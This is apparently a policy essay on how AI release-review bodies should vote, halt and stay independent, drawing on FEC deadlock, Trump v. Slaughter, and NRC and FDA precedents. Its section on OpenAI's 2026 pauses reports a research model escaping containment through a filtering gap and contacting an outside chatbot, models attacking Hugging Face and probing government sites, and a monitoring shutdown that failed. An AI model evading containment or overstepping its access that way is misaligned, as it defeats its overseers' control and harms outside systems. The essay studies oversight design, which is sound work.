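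Suppose a halt lapses without three votes in the confirmation vote. If each member misses that vote 20% of the time, a quarter of dangerous models go back on course for release. A safer rule keeps the halt in place until the body holds a valid vote, up to a fixed limit such as 30 days. The charter also has to stop one member from renewing the same halt every week, for example by allowing each member one halt per release unless new evidence appears.

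American courts use a rule of this kind. A single judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents. The test ban treaty also limits temporary measures. When a monitoring station breaks down, the head of the organisation can arrange a substitute for up to a year with the council's approval, and needs agreement again to renew it.

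Another way to limit false halts is to specify in advance what justifies one. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a formal veto over military and surveillance uses of AI research. Predefined thresholds would trigger it, a group would decide, the losing side could appeal, and the rules would protect objectors from retaliation. Their simple mathematical model doesn't test whether this works, since it assumes that a veto makes restraint fully enforceable and leaves out mistaken vetoes. They acknowledge that hostile actors could capture the veto. Protection from retaliation matters especially when a single member can halt a release, because everybody will know who did it.

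Current federal bills mostly give emergency powers to one official. An official with the accuracy of one member would wrongly halt 15% of the safe models that came up for a decision, and each halt would last as long as the order did. Congress could let one official act quickly and still reduce lasting mistakes by adding a sentence that makes emergency orders expire after two weeks unless a panel of several people confirms them. Under the House bill, a court might eventually correct some mistaken halts, but lawsuits are slow.

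### Go or no-go

Launch controllers use something close to a one-member halt. Shortly before a rocket launch, the launch director asks each specialist in turn for a "go" or "no-go" on one system, such as the propellant, the weather or the guidance computer. One no-go stops the countdown, and silence doesn't count as a go. The curse does little harm here because each specialist checks readings against limits that engineers set long before, and a mistaken hold often delays the launch by minutes or a day.

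A no-go has carried less weight at earlier meetings, where matters of judgement come up. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials questioned the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. The next morning a seal in a booster failed, and all seven astronauts died. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted no-go on the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin launched anyway. The crew came home safely, but that does not prove he was right to take the risk.

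Evidence about AI models includes both measurements and judgments. A cyber test with an agreed limit resembles a fuel pressure reading, and the person who runs it could safely have the power to stop the release whenever the result exceeds the limit. A reviewer's worry that a model behaved oddly during a long task resembles the engineers' worry about cold seals. In that case, letting one member halt the release until a vote gives her colleagues time to examine the worry without letting a manager talk her out of it overnight.

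### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026, and these pauses are the best public evidence on how quickly a developer can halt a model. Most of them stopped research rather than a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that after its models attacked Hugging Face, the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It made this stop in one broad decision but reviewed the jobs one by one before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

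Under the same document, on-call staff can order a pause without winning a vote or reaching an executive. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The August rule failed its first serious test. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, five times the half hour the rule allowed for serious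 alarms. No voting rule could have helped, because the people with authority to stop the model already knew about the alarm and the automatic shutdown had failed.

OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company told the Associated Press it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition. TechSpot reported that OpenAI would not resume training the affected model and planned a fresh run with further alignment improvements.

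By November the company had a better switch, a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how it works. Depending on the risk, a monitor that finds a problem can raise an alert or stop the job directly by sending the job's identifier to the control system. The next time the job asks to run the model, the software checks its permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions in a cache. If the control system breaks down, or somebody shuts it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until service returns. Engineers call this failing closed, and it is similar to a committee rule that refuses a release by default.

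A halt order now takes effect in under a minute, while a group needs hours to meet. This is the practical case for letting one person or one monitor act first. It applies only to models on computers the developer controls. An outside review body's order would take longer unless the law gave it a direct line to the people on call, because the body would also have to reach someone at the company and get them to obey.

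OpenAI also delayed an actual release, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Researchers had voiced the concerns, and the company weighed the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The case shows that staff objections can halt a launch at OpenAI, but the company did not say how many people had to agree to stop it.

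OpenAI's written framework also contains an automatic halt. Fortune (2026) quotes its promise to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" risk level until the company has specified the safeguards that level requires. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity. It paused many Astra jobs and let others continue under its strictest controls. A preset trigger still depends on who decides whether a model has met it, and that person has a good deal of discretion when the finding is only that the model might have.

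OpenAI reported that the pauses brought great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that customers will not pay for the extra computing power, and that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. A company that halts alone bears the whole burden, and its rivals may catch up. An order from a body with power over all developers would spread the burden more evenly.

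### Releases that nobody can take back

Those who want stops to be easy argue that a mistaken release may be permanent, which is clearly true for open weights. A body that approves an open-weight release by simple majority, expecting to correct mistakes with a quick halt, can't undo the release once the weights are published. A rule that lets one member halt a release therefore has to apply before publication, and if members do not respond, the release should be blocked.

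A hosted model is different because a quick halt limits the damage. With a false approval 99 times as bad as a false halt and 5% of models dangerous, four of five was the best threshold. If a halt after release would prevent nine tenths of the harm, the ratio falls to about 10 and a simple majority becomes the best rule. So the same reviewers, with the same test results, might sensibly require three votes to put a model on the company's servers and four to publish its weights. This depends on the halt working, and OpenAI's automatic halt failed in September.

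The number of votes needed for a lasting halt depends on the same costs. Suppose a body approved a hosted model by four votes to one, and a second member then changed her mind after seeing new reports. In the example, the new split of three to two puts the chance of danger at 1.9%, above the 1% cut-off for approval at a cost ratio of 99. On that reckoning, two members should be able to withdraw a model that needed four votes for approval. But customers have built products on the model by then, so withdrawing it may cost more than never releasing it would have. If it costs five times as much, the ratio falls to about 20 and withdrawal should require a majority. Several months of safe use would also count in the model's favour.

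People who worry about delay reply that waiting also harms users and cyber defenders, and that another developer may release something similar under weaker safeguards. Their argument is strongest after a clear vote. In the example, a model approved by four to one has about a 0.09% chance of being dangerous. Suppose further testing would catch half of the remaining dangerous models. At a cost ratio of 99, waiting is worthwhile only if it loses less than about 4% of the model's value, or roughly one month for a model with a useful life of two years. After a three-to-two vote, the same test would justify almost any delay. For a security tool that loses most of its value when attackers catch up, even a week could be too long, and the body would do better to release it first to vetted defenders while testing continues.

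## What do party-balance requirements do to decisions?

On its own, a party-balance requirement lets someone from the minority party see the evidence and dissent, if the president fills the seat. The minority can block a decision only if the law also requires more votes than one party can supply. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces limits on money in American campaigns, has both rules and regularly ties on disputed matters. Since June 2026, a president can probably also dismiss opposition members of most commissions at will, so a party-balance requirement without such a voting rule now guarantees very little.

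### Three of five and three of six

Most party-balanced commissions in the US have an odd number of seats. One party may hold up to three of the five seats at the FTC and two of the three at the Merit Systems Protection Board. Because these bodies decide by simple majority, the party with the extra seat, usually the president's, can win any vote that divides on party lines. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and no legal cap on how many one party may hold, but presidents have customarily left two to the other party.

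The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, and one party may hold at most three. Actions that need four votes in favour include making rules, opening investigations, approving penalties, issuing advisory opinions (answers to campaigns that ask whether a plan is legal) and going to court, even to defend the commission itself (Garrett, *Federal Election Commission*, a 2025 briefing for Congress). The requirement stays at four votes however many seats are empty, so no party can take these actions alone. Scott Thomas, a former commissioner, and his assistant Jeffrey Bowman wrote that Congress wanted the commission to act only through a "mixed majority" (cited in Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Election Commission*, 2015).

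A cap on the number of seats one party can hold does not require the remaining seats to go to the other main party. Steven Walther, who joined the Federal Election Commission on the recommendation of the Democratic leader Harry Reid, called himself an independent and often voted with the Democrats. A House bill, H.R. 1, would have cut the commission to five members, with at most two from any party and a fifth from neither main party. PolitiFact noted that a fifth member who turned out to be partisan could give one side a working majority for the first time.

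The table shows how the cap and the threshold work together, using the reviewers from the earlier examples, who each approve 85% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. The reviewers either judge separately or vote as two party blocs. Each bloc is as accurate as one member, and the blocs err independently.

| Seats by party and votes needed to approve | False approvals, separate judgement | False approvals, party blocs | False halts, separate judgement | False halts, party blocs |
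|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2, three votes | 5.8% | 20% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 3–2, four votes | 0.7% | 4% | 16.5% | 27.8% |
| 3–3, four votes | 1.7% | 4% | 4.7% | 27.8% |

When parties vote as blocs, a 3–2 commission under majority rule makes the same errors as one member deciding alone, because the larger bloc always wins. Requiring four votes means the parties must agree, which cuts false approvals to a fifth of the majority-rule rate but nearly doubles false halts. A sixth seat helps when members vote independently, since requiring four of six votes wrongly halts far fewer safe models than requiring four of five. If four votes were needed to halt a release instead of to approve it, as the election commission needs four to act against a campaign, two party blocs would let through 36% of dangerous models.

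### How often the election commission ties

Ties at the Federal Election Commission (FEC) were rare until about 2007. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the commission held 2,600 enforcement votes in the four years to 2007 and tied on 1% of them. In the next four years it brought 760 cases to a vote and tied on more than 13%. In Roll Call's *FEC Far From an Irretrievable Disaster* (2008), a former commissioner also put the earlier rate below 1%. Part of the increase may come from counting votes in one period and cases in the other, because a case can involve several votes and counts as tied if any of them ties.

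The rate of tied votes also varies by type of decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* covers the first year of the commission that took office in 2008. Members tied on about 13% of enforcement matters, about 17% of advisory opinions and no rulemakings, and in every tie they voted in party blocs. The parties probably still disagreed about rules, since commissioners who know they lack a fourth vote have little reason to hold a vote. Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic commissioner, complained that she and her colleagues could not find four votes to update the regulations, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Over a decade they also never found four votes to appeal a court ruling against the commission.

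The Congressional Research Service found ties in 24.4% of the enforcement cases that closed in 2014. For the same year, the Institute for Free Speech's *Delusions about “Dysfunction”* (2015), a defence of the commission, counted votes of every kind and found bipartisan agreement on 93% of them. On substantive votes the figure was 86%, which leaves 14% as ties. Another defence, the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, puts ties at less than 5% of substantive votes in a typical year and 20% to 30% in rare bad periods.

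The highest figure comes from answers to Congress that House Administration Committee Democrats published. Over several years, up to 313 enforcement cases, or 69%, included at least one motion that fell short of four votes. According to the answers, this overstates deadlock because a motion can fail and the next one pass. A motion can also fall short because members were missing or because most of them opposed it.

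For a release body, the share of cases matters more than the share of votes, because a developer wants to know what will happen to its model, not to each motion. A quarter of cases is a high rate. If 5% of models were dangerous, six members who judged separately, with the accuracy in the example, would tie on only about 4% of models.

Counting ties also understates the disagreement. In two cases closed in 2014, the commissioners voted unanimously that there was no reason to believe political groups had illegally coordinated, but three of them then wrote that the commission's own regulation did not cover some activity that was plainly coordination under the statute. Party division also affected how the agency was run. The post of general counsel, its top lawyer, was vacant for more than two years from July 2013 amid a reported stalemate, and a new enforcement manual stalled over how freely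 staff could share information with the Justice Department. By March 2015, 191 serious cases were waiting, more than a quarter of them over two years old.

*Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, a report by Holman and Winchester for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a decline in nearly every kind of work the commission does. Defenders of party balance answer that a tie often protects a campaign from an unjustified case, and that rules with support from both parties carry more weight. Nobody has an independent record of which complaints deserved a penalty, so the tie rate measures disagreement but not error.

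The election commission is also an unusually hard test of party balance because its members judge the parties' own fundraising, and many are former party lawyers or congressional staff. AI does not yet divide the parties as clearly, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. A release body with the same rules would probably tie less often at first, but that could change quickly if one party made AI an election issue.

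### Do opposition members really differ?

A cap achieves little if the president can fill the other party's seats with people who agree with him. In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), the law professors Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel tested whether presidents do this, using campaign donations to estimate the ideology of several hundred appointees to 23 agencies. Opposition-party appointees were usually far apart ideologically from the presidents who chose them, and the distance had grown over time. Feinstein and Hemel attribute this mainly to the parties sorting by ideology, which has left Republican presidents, for example, with few conservative Democrats to choose from.

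Donations are an imperfect guide to how somebody will vote on a technical case, because they measure general political outlook. Daniel Ho's earlier study, *Congressional Agency Control* (2007), looked at actual votes at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones. He found that a commissioner's party helped predict the vote even after accounting for which president had appointed them. Together the two studies make a good case that caps put different people on commissions and that those people vote differently, but neither shows that the decisions were better.

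Neal Devins and David Lewis argued in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008) that polarisation had made opposition commissioners more loyal to their party. A new president could therefore face a hostile majority until enough terms expired, but once he had his own majority, it tended to follow him. On this account, the old commission design delayed presidential control more than it prevented it. A release body built the same way might apply one standard of caution for a year or two after an election and then switch to another.

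Polarisation therefore makes a cap on members from one party more effective and a tie more likely. A second party may not improve judgement about AI models, since Democrats and Republicans would still read the same test report. They are more likely to differ over how much risk is acceptable, and a body might well want both views represented.

### How commissions lose their quorum

Party balance relies on presidents and senators to keep nominating and confirming people, including people they dislike. When they stop, a body that needs a fixed quorum or number of votes can lose the power to act.

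| Body | Period without a quorum | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission | January to June 2008 | 6 months |
| Labour board | January 2008 to March 2010 | 27 months |
| Merit board | January 2017 to March 2022 | 5 years 2 months |
| Election commission | August 2019 to June 2020 | 9 months |
| Election commission | July to December 2020 | 6 months |
| Labour board | January to December 2025, with short breaks | About 11 months |
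| Election commission | From the end of April 2025 | 19 months by December 2026 |

The election commission has lacked a quorum for about 40 of the 228 months since the start of 2008, more than a sixth of the time.

During its first gap in membership, the US labour board had only two members, a Democrat and a Republican, who issued almost 600 decisions on which they agreed. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the law required at least three members, which put all of those decisions in doubt. The case is a warning about quorum rules, but it also shows that two members from opposing parties could agree on hundreds of routine disputes.

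The merit board went the longest without a quorum. Its administrative judges kept issuing first rulings on federal workers' complaints, but nobody could decide appeals to the board, and from March 2019 it had no members. About 3,800 cases were waiting when new members arrived in 2022. The board lost its quorum again for several months in 2025.

The labour board's second gap began in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member, leaving the board with two members. Lower courts briefly reinstated her before the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while her case continued. Regional offices kept running union elections and investigating complaints, but the board couldn't decide appeals. The Senate confirmed two new members that December.

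The election commission fell from six members to three between January and the end of April 2025, as one Republican resigned to work for the vice president, Trump dismissed Weintraub, and a second Republican left. A third Republican left in October. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood 2026) reports that more than 300 enforcement matters have piled up. About a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, so further delay could rule those penalties out. FEC statistics show 148 enforcement cases closed in 2025 and none in the part of 2026 that they cover. Routine fines for late reports also fell, from 92 to none.

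The two remaining commissioners, both Democrats, could do even less than a small group normally can. A rule the commission adopted in 2007 lets a small group of members approve minor matters, such as educational guides and some staff appointments, but a motion fails if all its supporters belong to one party. Garrett notes that the two Democrats appear to be the first members affected by this restriction.

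Trump nominated two Republicans to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026, and the Senate was due to vote on them on 7 December. If confirmed, they would give the commission two members from each party. Decisions need at least four votes, so every decision would have to be unanimous. Four reviewers with the accuracy in the example would reject 48% of safe models under that rule. The Senate changes hands in January, and *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reports former commissioners' warning that Democrats could then block nominees "indefinitely".

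Letting members stay until a successor arrives reduces the risk of such gaps. In late 2015, five of the six election commissioners were serving past the end of their terms, one of them since 2007. But the president and the Senate can replace such members whenever they agree on a successor, so they have less job security than members in mid-term.

### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

Until 2026, the law generally protected members of these commissions from dismissal for political reasons. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he alleged none of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

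On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove at will the officials who use it on his behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected the FTC's members from removal at will on the theory that their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts considered the modern FTC executive because it makes binding rules, judges cases against companies in-house, and sues in federal court. A federal body that could refuse or halt a model release would almost certainly use at least one of these powers.

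The three dissenters argued that the ruling upset a practice that goes back to the first independent commission in 1887. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them.

The Court did not decide whether party caps are constitutional. Roberts mentioned partisan balance only in a list of possible ways to read the 1935 case. In a footnote he described the Court's usual practice of striking out an invalid removal clause and keeping the rest of the statute, which suggests that the caps remain law for now. But he also wrote that Congress and the courts may not "saddle" a president with officers he cannot work with. A president who wanted to appoint five members of his own party could quote that line. Defenders of the caps would answer that the ruling concerns removal, and that Congress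 has always set qualifications for the offices it creates.

A president has little need to bring that case, because a cap sets a maximum for each party but no minimum. Without breaking the cap, he can dismiss the opposition members, nominate no replacements and leave his own party's members in charge. The dismissals at the FTC left two commissioners, both Republicans, which is within the limit of three. They could keep working because the FTC's quorum shrinks with its membership. The same tactic would stop enforcement at the election commission, where enforcement takes four votes and a party can hold only three seats.

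The Federal Reserve may be an exception. Roberts noted that it follows the tradition of the first two national banks, which presidents never fully controlled. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices kept Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while she contests her dismissal. Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the Court upheld the governors' protection. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) says the constitutional question is still open. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and says it concerned Cook's right to argue her case. A new AI commission would have no eighteenth-century predecessor, so it could hardly claim the same exception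 on any of these readings.

### What an AI body could still balance

Voting rules are the simplest tool left to Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and that a supermajority requirement on a party-balanced commission would force the majority to win over a minority member. A four-vote rule would do this on a five-seat body with at most three members from one party. The president could still dismiss a minority member who voted against him, but the body would then have one fewer vote available until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

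Whether a four-vote rule deters a president from leaving the minority party's seats empty depends on what happens to a model when the body lacks the votes to act. In a licensing system, the model can't be released, so developers would press the president to fill the seats. If the body instead needed four votes to halt a model, a president who wanted fewer restrictions could get them by leaving the seats empty. A four-vote rule therefore protects the minority's role much better in a licensing system. Even there, the president could nominate an independent who shared his views, unless the law reserved some seats for the other main party.

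Drafters could also divide the appointments among several authorities. Congress tried this with the election commission, which originally had two members chosen by the president, two by the speaker of the House and two by the Senate's president pro tempore. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that congressional leaders could not make such appointments. Senator Warner's risk board would avoid that problem by having several executive officials choose members, but those officials all answer to the president. The Court hasn't said whether the president could directly dismiss members appointed by a department head. Even if he couldn't, he could put pressure on the department head who appointed them.

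Warner's board might have a better claim to independence because it is weak. The Court distinguished executive power from work that only investigates and informs. A board that tested models and published its findings, but had no power over releases, might therefore keep protected terms and party-balanced seats. Congress would then have to choose between giving the board power to stop a model and protecting it from presidential control.

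The ruling interprets the federal president's powers, so it does not cover state bodies. California's privacy agency has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general, a state Senate committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each, so no single official can replace a majority. A state could give a similar board power over releases, if its constitution allows. The greater danger is that Congress could override the state law, as the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose several kinds of duties on developers.

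Private bodies have even more freedom. An industry-funded standards organisation like the one Hassabis proposes could reserve seats for developers, security researchers and the public, and write protection from dismissal into its bylaws. But private status does not secure this freedom if the body wields government power. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Supreme Court treated members of the board that oversees company auditors as government officers, although the board is legally a private non-profit. If a private body's refusal became binding only after a federal official adopted it, the president could dismiss the official instead.

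Balance by expertise has the best chance of surviving within the federal government. Congress could require one seat each for cybersecurity, biology, machine learning and public safety, and could bar a vote on a cyber risk unless the cyber member took part. The "saddle" argument has less force against such seats because the case for them doesn't depend on keeping members at odds with the president. The president could still dismiss a specialist whose findings he disliked, but he would have to appoint another specialist in her place. Seats defined by skill are also more likely than party seats to reduce correlated errors, because specialists can draw on separate evidence. The qualifications would need to be more specific than those for the election commission, whose members must by law have "experience, integrity, impartiality, and good judgment", a standard that almost any nominee can claim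 to meet.

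## Is one administrator faster or more accurate than a commission?

One administrator can almost certainly act faster than a commission when a decision is needed within hours, because nobody has to call a meeting. There is much less evidence that a single head shortens reviews that last months or years, since staff work takes up most of that time. Groups have been more accurate in laboratory studies, where five people deciding together made about a third fewer mistakes than the same people deciding alone. Real agencies rarely match either form exactly, since many administrators have advisory panels and many commissions have a chair who runs the staff.

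### The case for each form

In 1971 President Nixon's Ash Council, an advisory group led by the businessman Roy Ash, examined seven federal commissions and recommended putting single administrators in charge of most of their work. It argued that when several members share a decision, no one is accountable for it. It also thought that commissions lose time on compromises, settle cases one by one without forming a policy, and struggle to attract good managers, who would rather run an agency than hold one vote in five. The council made an exception for the Federal Communications Commission because it did not want one person to have so much influence over broadcasting. Congress did not adopt the plan. The council reasoned mainly from how organisations ought to work, so its claims about speed and quality still needed testing.

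Commissions may be less coherent because majority votes can contradict each other in a way that a single administrator's decisions can't. Suppose a three-member body may approve a model if its capabilities are harmless or if its safeguards work. One member thinks the capabilities are harmless but the safeguards are weak. The second thinks the capabilities are dangerous but the safeguards work, and the third thinks the capabilities are dangerous and the safeguards are weak. The body approves the model by 2 to 1. Yet if members vote on each question separately, they find by 2 to 1 that the capabilities are dangerous and by 2 to 1 that the safeguards are weak, which are grounds for refusal. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. A commission can reduce this risk by deciding in advance whether to vote on the findings or on the release.

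Supporters of commissions, including Sunstein in his proposal for AI, expect members to improve one another's judgement. Staggered terms should also keep policy from changing abruptly, and an industry needs three allies to capture a five-member body. If a developer had a 20% chance of winning over each member independently, it would control a majority only 5.8% of the time. That protection disappears if one person chooses all the members for their loyalty. Continuity has also been weaker since *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had already dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025, before that ruling.

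### Three Mile Island and the nuclear commission

During the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, discussed for days whether to advise an evacuation. Their chairman, Joseph Hendrie, complained to his colleagues that the governor's information was ambiguous and his own was nonexistent, a problem that a single administrator would also have had.

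An inquiry appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny recommended replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission with an agency run by one administrator. The president would appoint the administrator to a long term that did not end with the president's own, but could dismiss them at any time. A member of the inquiry told TIME that collegial bodies delay decisions while "searching for the lowest common denominator of agreement".

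In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (January 1980), Congress's auditors at GAO concluded that the agency was slow, indecisive and cautious mainly because its commissioners failed to lead. The commissioners had set no measurable goals and usually let the staff decide when the agency needed a new policy. If GAO was right to blame the commissioners more than the commission structure, a commission with a stronger chair might do as well as an administrator.

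Carter's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* left the full Nuclear Regulatory Commission in control of policy, rules and the judging of cases, but gave its chair more power over management. In his message to Congress, reproduced on govinfo, he promised that the public could hold one person accountable for carrying out the commission's policies. In May, Carter (1980) amended the plan to give the other members more say over senior appointments, and wrote that he wanted to preserve "the advantages of the Commission form".

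The plan gives emergency powers to the chair alone. The chair must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other members informed as far as the emergency allows, and give them a full report afterwards (U.S. Code, 2010). A later provision, the U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman*, requires the chair to notify the members and four congressional committees within one day of starting to use the powers. The plan does not require the members to confirm the chair's actions by a vote. A release body could copy most of these rules for an emergency halt and add an expiry date.

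Gregory Jaczko, a later chairman, used the emergency powers in March 2011, after the Fukushima meltdowns. The powers cover emergencies at NRC-regulated facilities. His colleagues complained that he had not told them clearly what he was doing, and that October the other four members, two from each party, complained to the White House about how he ran the agency. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2012) concluded that Congress had never meant one individual to regulate nuclear power. Jaczko announced his resignation in May 2012. His colleagues could not remove him, but they had the standing and information to object, which an administrator's subordinates often lack.

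The vote on two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how much the choice between one administrator and a commission can matter. In February 2012 the commission licensed the reactors by 4 to 1. Jaczko voted against because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would make the safety changes prompted by Fukushima. If he had been the sole administrator, the company would have had to accept that condition or wait. The reactors have since opened without a serious accident, but that is little evidence about the risk of one, which should be very small in any year.

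### How long a nuclear licence takes

In two well-documented licensing cases, the commissioners' own part of the work was short, so seeking agreement could have added only a little time. The company behind Vogtle applied in March 2008, the NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2011, and the commissioners voted six months later. For Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee, the staff accepted the application in November 2021, and the commissioners held their hearing in October 2023 and authorised construction that December. One administrator might have saved some of those last months, but not the years of staff review before them.

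The staff have also become faster while the agency's structure stayed the same. They finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application. Congress had passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing, and an executive order of May 2025 set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Vogtle is not fully comparable with the newer projects, because it needed permission to build and operate its reactors while they sought only permission to build. Still, a five-seat agency can evidently work much faster when Congress or the president pushes it.

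An opinion article in City Journal attributes gridlock at the NRC to its structure and proposes replacing its five members with one administrator who reports to the Secretary of Energy. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the reactor industry's trade association, has a strong interest in quick licences, but its *Accelerating NRC Reform* recommends modernising the agency rather than replacing it.

Nuclear licensing is a poor guide to how much hearings and voting would delay AI decisions. Two months of hearings and voting add little when staff need two years for a review, but they would triple the length of a 30-day model review. American law also slows commissions. The Government in the Sunshine Act generally requires multi-member bodies to announce their meetings a week ahead and hold them in public, but it does not apply to an agency with one head. A majority can shorten the notice for urgent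 business, and many commissions vote in writing. An AI commission with a 30-day limit would have to use these options routinely, or the notice period would take up almost a quarter of its time.

### How often drug officials overrule their panels

One FDA official signs each decision on whether a drug reaches the market. The commissioner delegates most approvals to the directors of the agency's centers and offices, who can consult an advisory panel first but are not bound by its vote. This is the closest large-scale example of a single administrator with advisers.

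Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined all 376 FDA advisory panel meetings that held votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the panel's advice 22% of the time. It was stricter than the panel in three quarters of these cases and more lenient in the rest. Disagreement was more common when the panel was divided. Zhang and colleagues found no link between disagreement and panel members' conflicts of interest, media coverage or statements by members of the public.

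A later study seems to find the opposite. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of panel votes. The agency eventually approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that panels had voted against, and never approved 5 of the 147 that they had supported. Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers tracked the drugs after the vote. After one year, the agency had not approved 22 of 149 drugs with the panel's support, and had approved 8 of 66 without it. Companies later returned with more evidence or a revised application. The median time from vote to approval was 74 days for drugs with the panel's support and 700 days for those without it.

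Officials are therefore stricter than their panels at first and more lenient in the long run. Neither pattern shows who was right. A drug approved years after a negative vote may have better evidence by then, and the agency rarely asked the panel to reconsider. Panels also make doubtful decisions. Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that in July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides (short protein fragments) despite a lack of substantive evidence that they worked or were safe. Fidler calls the vote a victory for the health secretary's agenda.

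The official also decides whether to consult advisers at all. Daval and colleagues counted 50 panel meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and cite an earlier finding that the share of new drugs that went to a panel before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. In the five-member example, an official who always followed a majority of her five advisers would let through 5.8% of dangerous models. If she ignored them in one case in eight, that would rise only to 7.6%. If she consulted them on just half of the models, it would rise to 12.9%, and false halts would rise from 2.7% to 8.8%. A law that gives one official power over releases can keep much of a group's accuracy, but probably only if it requires her to consult the group.

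### One official against the reviewers

An official who disagrees with the staff can overrule them, as happened with Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's center for biological products, approved it for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk. Marks wrote in *Center Director Decisional Memo* that he had read the staff's reviews and recommendations, but he decided against them. He relied on evidence that treated muscles produced a shortened form of the protein these patients lack, which he thought was reasonably likely to help them.

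A larger trial then missed its main goal, but in June 2024 Marks extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk. His second memo, which the FDA published, concluded that the new data had verified the benefit in the original group. In *Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy* (2025), Public Citizen objected that both approvals happened because one director overruled the agency's scientists, and called for a different way to settle such disputes.

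By June 2025 the FDA (2025) had received two reports of boys who could not walk and had died of liver failure after treatment. In November it added its strongest type of warning to the label and limited the therapy to patients who can walk. Marks had left by then, and the center's new director, Vinay Prasad, had criticised the approvals before he took the post.

A vote would not necessarily have prevented the harm. An outside panel supported the first approval by 8 to 6, so a majority rule would have produced the same result in 2023. No panel voted on the 2024 extension, which opened the therapy to the group in which the two boys died. One argument for Marks's position is that refusing a useful drug does great harm when a disease is fatal and has few treatments, so an official may reasonably accept weaker evidence than the staff would.

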